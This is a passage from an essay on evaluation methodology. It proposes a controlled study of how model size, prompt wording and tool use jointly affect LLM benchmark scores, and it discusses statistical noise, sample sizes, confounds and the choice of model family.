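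A comparison of generations can also disprove a general claim, such as that newer models no longer have a certain weakness, because one current model with that weakness is a counterexample. Vendrow and colleagues found that leading models in January 2025 still failed some very simple questions after faulty questions had been removed. When asked to name the second of two events, several models gave the first more than 85 per cent of the time on certain questions.

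Weaknesses shared by models from different developers are especially useful to find. The five newer models that Churilov tested came from four companies, and all five invented the same 104 package names. This result does not show how model size affects such errors, but people who run package registries can use it to identify names an attacker might try to register.

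## What a controlled study would have to show

Most experiments so far vary one or two factors at a time. A unified-model ablation would vary model size, prompt and tools in the same experiment. It would use one model family at several sizes, with the same questions and harness throughout, and score every size under each of several prompts, with and without tools. If the small model were tested with one prompt and the large model with another, nobody could tell an effect of size from an effect of wording.

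### Three quantities and an invented example

Let p(N, w, t) be the score of a model with N parameters under wording w, where t is 1 with tools and 0 without. Let S(N, t) be the model's prompt sensitivity, such as the standard deviation of its scores over the wordings. Let G(N) be its tool gain, p(N, w, 1) − p(N, w, 0), averaged over the wordings. A comparison of a small model with a large one then gives three quantities:

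- change in prompt sensitivity = S(large, 0) − S(small, 0)
- change in tool gain = G(large) − G(small)
- joint effect = [S(large, 1) − S(large, 0)] − [S(small, 1) − S(small, 0)]

The joint effect measures whether tools change prompt sensitivity differently at different model sizes. It is negative if tools reduce prompt sensitivity more in the large model than in the small one, or increase it less.

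In the simplest case there are two prompts, A and B, and S is the gap between their scores. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Tools | Prompt A | Prompt B | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Off | 40% | 30% | 10 | 0.44 |
| Small | On | 60% | 45% | 15 | 0.61 |
| Large | Off | 80% | 76% | 4 | 0.23 |
| Large | On | 86% | 85% | 1 | 0.08 |

Without tools, the gap is 10 points for the small model and 4 for the large one, so prompt sensitivity falls by 6 points. The average tool gain falls by 10 points, from 17.5 for the small model to 7.5 for the large one. Tools widen the small model's gap by 5 points and narrow the large model's by 3, so the joint effect is −3 − 5 = −8 points.

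A study with only one prompt could not measure the joint effect, and its estimate of how tool gain changes with model size would depend on the prompt it used. From the small model to the large one, the gain falls by 14 points under prompt A and by 6 under prompt B.

In log-odds, all three quantities keep their signs, but the tool gain falls by less than a third, from 0.73 to 0.51, whereas in points it falls by more than half. The change in prompt sensitivity is −0.21 and the joint effect is −0.32. The ceiling effect explains only part of the narrowing of the large model's gap between prompts. If tools had left that gap at 0.23 in log-odds, the model would have scored about 83 per cent with prompt B and the gap would have been 3 points instead of 1.

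With more than two model sizes, researchers can fit a line relating each quantity to the logarithm of the parameter count and report the slope per tenfold increase in size. They should also show the individual points, because some earlier results peak or dip at a middle size.

### Telling an effect from noise

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so running the same test twice gives slightly different scores. This noise can raise or lower the measured gain from tools, but it tends to increase the measured spread in scores across prompt wordings.

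Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The run-to-run variance of a single answer then averages 1/6. On 500 such questions, the score from one run would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points from this noise alone. Even if five prompt wordings worked equally well, the gap between their highest and lowest scores would average about 4 points with one run per wording, or about 2 points with five.

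A model that gets nearly every question right varies little from run to run, so noise alone can make a small model look more sensitive to prompt wording than a large one. Researchers can estimate this noise by running each prompt several times with different random seeds, then subtract its variance from the variance across wordings. Romanou and colleagues could not do this because they ran each prompt once.

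Repeated runs also matter when measuring tool gain. In Bellam's data, run-to-run noise made up 38 to 89 per cent of the variance of a per-task difference. If those shares describe single runs, averaging five runs per task shrinks the standard error by 17 to 46 per cent, as much as testing 1.4 to 3.5 times as many tasks would.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from random variation in their answers typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the noise from random variation.

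Pairing, which means comparing models question by question, reduces the second kind because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Wang gives the example of models that score about 50 per cent on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. An unpaired comparison with one run each needs a difference of 11 points to reach statistical significance. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Every model in the ablation answers every question under every condition, so all the comparisons can be paired.

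Miller advises against turning the randomness off as a substitute for repeats, because it changes how the model behaves and can increase the variance that repeats cannot remove. In the example above, the variance of the model's chance of success across questions is 1/12. If the questions are true-or-false and the model always gives its more probable answer, each chance becomes 0 or 1 and the variance triples to 1/4.

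Turning it off doesn't guarantee the same answers every time either. Bellam ran 485 development tasks twice this way, and 27 came out differently. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated one set of table questions, nearly half the answers changed.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. Extended to an effect that adds and subtracts m scores, all with the same noise, it becomes

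n = 7.85 × (ω² + mσ²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the size of the effect to detect, ω² is how much the true effect varies between questions, σ² is the run-to-run variance of one answer, and K is the number of runs. The constant 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The value of m is 2 for the tool gain under one prompt and 8 for the joint effect with two model sizes and two prompts.

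If σ² is 1/6 and ω² is 1/9 (another of Miller's illustrative values), detecting an 8-point tool gain with five runs takes about 220 questions, and detecting an 8-point joint effect takes about 460. With one run, the 8-point joint effect takes about 1,770 questions. A 3-point joint effect takes about 3,300 even with five runs. The true ω² may well be larger for the joint effect, so researchers would need a pilot study to estimate it.

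These figures assume that the questions are independent. Ten versions of one question count as one question, and results on questions about the same passage also tend to be correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error.

The wordings tested are also a sample of the possible ones. If their effects follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from five wordings has a standard error of about 35 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent for 20 wordings. A study with five wordings could easily miss even a halving of prompt sensitivity between two model sizes.

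### What else has to stay the same

The study needs placebo tools like Bellam's at every model size, to separate the benefit of a tool's information from the effects of a longer prompt and extra steps. The placebos should return plausible but useless output, because tools that always reply "no information" partly test how a model handles a tool that seems broken. Another condition should put the real tool's output directly in the prompt, to show how much depends on the model's decision to call the tool.

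The tasks should be newer than the models. Larger models may remember more published answers, which would reduce how much they gain from tools. They may also remember a question best in its published wording, which would make them look sensitive to rewording.

Memorisation is hard to detect from scores alone. Bellam flagged a model if its score without any access to the code was more than half its score with the basic tools, and four of the six Qwen3 models met this criterion. But Qwen3 4B and 32B also met it on tasks that developers created after the models came out. On those tasks, Qwen3 4B scored 17.7 per cent without access and 18.7 per cent with the basic tools. The flag probably responds to issues whose text names the function that needs changing, so it can't replace testing on new tasks.

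Researchers also have to check the grader and the answer key under every prompt. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven open models with three prompt styles on four benchmarks. In their first version of TruthfulQA, the correct answer to all 500 questions was option A, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100 per cent and looked perfectly steady across prompts. After they shuffled the options, the same strategy would have scored 23.8 per cent. They also traced some of one model's maths failures to responses with no final answer that the grader could extract.

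Grading by the probability of the correct option would be a mistake in a study of prompts, although Miller recommends it where possible because it removes run-to-run noise. On questions about graphs, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the median spread between pairs of models fell from 25 to 5 points when they read the models' preferred option after an "ANSWER:" line instead of from the first token of the response.

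Reasoning effort needs to match too, since the gains Bellam found from tools shrank when the models reasoned before each step. The study should compare all sizes with reasoning off, and again with it on. Limits on steps and text are harder to match, because the same limit can constrain one model more than another. With only the basic tools, Qwen3 4B took an average of 15.1 steps per task and the 32-billion-parameter model took 5.1. Across all sets of tools, the smaller model reached the 30-step limit in 14.3 per cent of runs and the larger in 0.5 per cent. Repeating part of the study with a higher limit would show whether the step limit affects the result.

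Large models often run at reduced numerical precision to fit in memory. Bellam ran Qwen3 32B with 8-bit numbers and the smaller models with 16-bit numbers. As a check, Bellam ran the 14-billion-parameter model at both precisions and found no clear difference in any of the four sets of tools tested. Stronger compression can have a larger effect. When Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, reduced Qwen3 4B to 4-bit numbers, the accuracy of its written steps fell from 96 to 88 per cent.

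Finally, failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) measures how many points models lose when their tool set contains duplicates. In one test, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 20.0, 16.2 and 16.0 points, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. If those errors are independent, the smallest model could have lost anywhere from 11 points less to 19 points more than the largest, a range compatible with either no relation to size or a strong one.

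An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter. Researchers first set a margin within which they would consider a difference negligible, then check that the whole interval for the measured difference lies inside it. Bellam used a margin of 3 points to compare results from two makes of chip. On one measure of success, each of the five models' scores differed by at most 1.1 points between the two makes, and all five 90 per cent intervals fell inside the margin.

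### Size or capability

Even in a well-controlled study, larger models may be steadier because of their size or because they are better at the task, as a well-trained small model might also be. The same problem arose in Xin's study of 25 open models, which examined a different property: how far a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes down.

The models had to track four letters in four numbered boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. If everything the model wrote afterwards followed correctly from the wrong arrangement, it was relying on its written steps.

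Across all 25 models, reliance on the written steps had a correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy of those steps. Reliance also rose with size in Qwen3, from 16–18 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100 per cent at 14 billion. Yet Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B both wrote correct steps in about 93 per cent of cases and relied on them in 85 per cent, even though the Gemma model is more than twice the size.

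The two versions of Qwen3 1.7B are the clearest example because they have the same number of parameters. The base version, which had only pre-training, wrote correct steps in 53 per cent of cases and relied on them in 38 per cent. For the post-trained version, the figures were 93 and 85 per cent.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a model that cannot carry out swaps cannot follow the consequences of an altered one. Xin therefore looked only at problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the change. Among the 12 models that were right at least half the time, reliance still rose with size (rank correlation 0.80). Xin concludes that size matters even when correctness is the same. However, a model counts as relying on the altered step only if it also carries out the remaining swaps correctly, and larger models are better at that, so some of the remaining trend may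 reflect capability.

A unified-model ablation should report the effect of size both with and without matching models for capability. The unmatched effect shows whether the larger models in a family are steadier, which is the practical question. The matched effect shows whether size makes a difference among equally capable models. The study should not report the matched effect alone, because if size makes models steadier by making them more capable, matching removes the effect the study set out to find.

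Researchers can match models by comparing them on questions where they have equal success rates without tools. They should estimate those rates from separate runs, or regression to the mean will distort the comparison. They can also use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, because a partly trained large model may be about as capable as a fully trained small one. This approach needs tasks that the checkpoints can do. Xin included eight checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, but even the best wrote correct steps in only 20 per cent of cases.

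### Which model family to use

The models should come from one family. In an exploratory analysis by Huang and colleagues, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely in their sensitivity to social cues. A trend line across families would depend heavily on which model represented each size.

No available family is ideal. The training-data column below draws on Xin for all the families except Pythia.

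| Family | Training data at different sizes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same data in the same order | Too weak for most tasks with tools |
| OLMo 2 | About 4 trillion tokens for the finished 1B and 7B models, with checkpoints | Weak at multi-step tasks |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens at every size | Post-training method changes between 14B and 32B |
| Gemma 3 | More tokens for larger models | Size and data rise together |

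Pythia suits a study of prompts but not of tools, because its models were not trained to follow instructions and would fail most tasks with tools whatever the tools returned. The larger Gemma 3 models were trained on more text, so an apparent effect of size could be an effect of the extra text. Qwen3 avoids this problem, but its smaller models were trained partly on the outputs of its larger ones.

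According to the Qwen Team's technical report, the five dense models with up to 14 billion parameters went through distillation in post-training, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through a longer process. Distillation could make the sizes look more alike, as the first section noted, but the change in method could also create a difference between 14 and 32 billion parameters that scale didn't cause.

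This matters for Bellam's results because tool gain, measured in points, drops most sharply at that step, from 7.3 to 2.6. But the change of method cannot explain the whole trend, because the gain had already fallen from 0.75 to 0.33 in log-odds between 4 and 14 billion parameters, where all the models were trained with distillation.

Other families have similar complications. Google trained the Gemma 3 models with distillation, and Meta used the outputs of larger Llama models to train the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Researchers could check for this by repeating the prompt tests on base models. In Xin's study, the base and post-trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters differed by no more than 3 points in reliance, counting only problems where the earlier steps were correct. Prompt sensitivity may not follow the same pattern. A developer could isolate the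 effect of distillation by training two copies of a small model, one with distillation and one without.

Even the parameter count can be ambiguous. Manik and Wang give Gemma 4 E2B 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with its embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers. Gemma 4 12B is about five times as large by the first count and a little over twice as large by the second. The study should also leave out mixture-of-experts models or analyse them separately, since Qin and colleagues found them more sensitive to prompts than dense models.

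For now, the best choice is probably the dense Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, with the 32-billion-parameter model reported separately. A second family would serve as a check, since trends can change even between releases from the same developer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) scores how well models can tell when a tool is warranted. In Qwen3, the score rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion, but in Qwen3.5 it peaked at 9 billion. Bellam plans to repeat the tool study with the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3.

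### How close existing studies come

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski come closest to crossing all three factors. Alongside their main comparison, they ran four dense Qwen3 models under all five wordings, with and without tools.

However, their main measure is the difference between two models' scores, so it doesn't show how sensitive either model is. If a rewording lowers both scores by 10 points, the difference stays the same. To find the joint effect, a researcher would calculate the spread of each Qwen3 model's scores across wordings, with and without tools, and compare the change across model sizes. With only five wordings, that estimate would be imprecise. The models also always gave their most probable answer, so there are no repeated samples for estimating noise.

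Bellam crossed size with tools, but tested the two paraphrases only on the small model with the full set of tools and the large model with the basic set. The results therefore cannot show how wording changes the amount either model gains from tools. Romanou et al. and Qin et al. crossed size with wording but did not use tools.

Filling the gap would take little compute. Bellam's main study took 170,500 runs and about 60 hours on a single chip. Testing the six dense Qwen3 models on 500 tasks, with every combination of ten wordings, three conditions (basic tools, full tools and placebo) and five seeds, would take 450,000 runs, or about 160 chip-hours at the same speed. Repeating it with reasoning on would take more compute, because the models write much more text.

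### How to read the results

Researchers should choose the measure and the margin before they see any results. For example, they might decide that a change of less than 0.10 in the log-odds standard deviation per tenfold increase in parameters is too small to matter. The table uses invented intervals to show how they could then interpret different results for prompt sensitivity.

| Interval for the slope | Interpretation |
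|---|---|
| −0.25 to −0.12 | Sensitivity falls with size |
| 0.12 to 0.25 | Sensitivity rises with size |
| −0.06 to 0.05 | No relation large enough to matter |
| −0.08 to −0.02 | A real fall, but too small to matter |
| −0.30 to 0.15 | The study is too small to tell |

The same approach works for tool gain and the joint effect, each with its own margin. A slope near zero supports "no relation" only if the results for each model size also lie close to the fitted line, because an effect that rises with size and then falls by the same amount can also have a slope of zero.

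If sensitivity falls with model size in percentage points but not in log-odds, users of larger models will see fewer changed answers, but those models respond to wording as strongly as smaller ones do. If it falls in log-odds, but not once models are matched for capability, a better-trained small model should be about as steady as a large one. If it still falls after matching, that would be the best evidence that size itself matters.

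For tool gain, the study should group questions by how often each model finds the needed information without the tool. If the gain falls with model size overall but rises on questions where only the tool has the information, larger models need tools less often and use them better when they do need them. If the gain falls on those questions too, that would contradict this explanation and suggest that larger models rely less on tools even when they need them.

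The joint effect determines whether the first two results can be interpreted separately. If it lies within its margin, a trend in prompt sensitivity measured without tools also applies with them. If it is clearly negative, as in the invented example, measurements without tools understate the larger model's advantage. If it is positive, tools reduce or reverse that advantage.

### Whether the results would apply to frontier models

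Results from models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters may not hold for frontier models, which are probably much larger and have had far more post-training. Trends can change even within a modest range of sizes. Xin found that reliance in the post-trained Qwen3 models jumped from 18 to 85 per cent between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, then rose only to 91 per cent at 4 billion. A straight line through the first two sizes would have passed 100 per cent well before 4 billion.

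This objection limits what the study could show, but it would still be worth knowing whether size affects prompt sensitivity within an open family. A clear finding that it doesn't would disprove the general claim that larger models are always steadier. Researchers could also test how far a trend extends by fitting it to the smaller models in a family, publishing a prediction for the largest, and only then testing that model. The Llama 3 family, for instance, goes up to 405 billion parameters. A successful prediction would make it more reasonable to extrapolate further, though differences in training would remain.

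Developers could answer the question for their own models without revealing parameter counts. Several sell small, medium and large versions of a model, and they could test every version with and without tools, using the same prompts, harness and reasoning effort. They would need to say which versions were trained on the outputs of others. To show relative size, they could publish the ratio of training compute between versions, such as 1:4:20, instead of absolute amounts.

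The study would be most useful if it released results for each question, with several runs per question. Wang recommends that leaderboards do this so that outsiders can separate the kinds of noise and make paired comparisons themselves. If a developer can't release individual results, Miller recommends reporting at least the paired difference between models, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. The developer would have to report these figures for each prompt and tool condition, because an average over prompts would hide the prompt sensitivity that the study is meant to measure.
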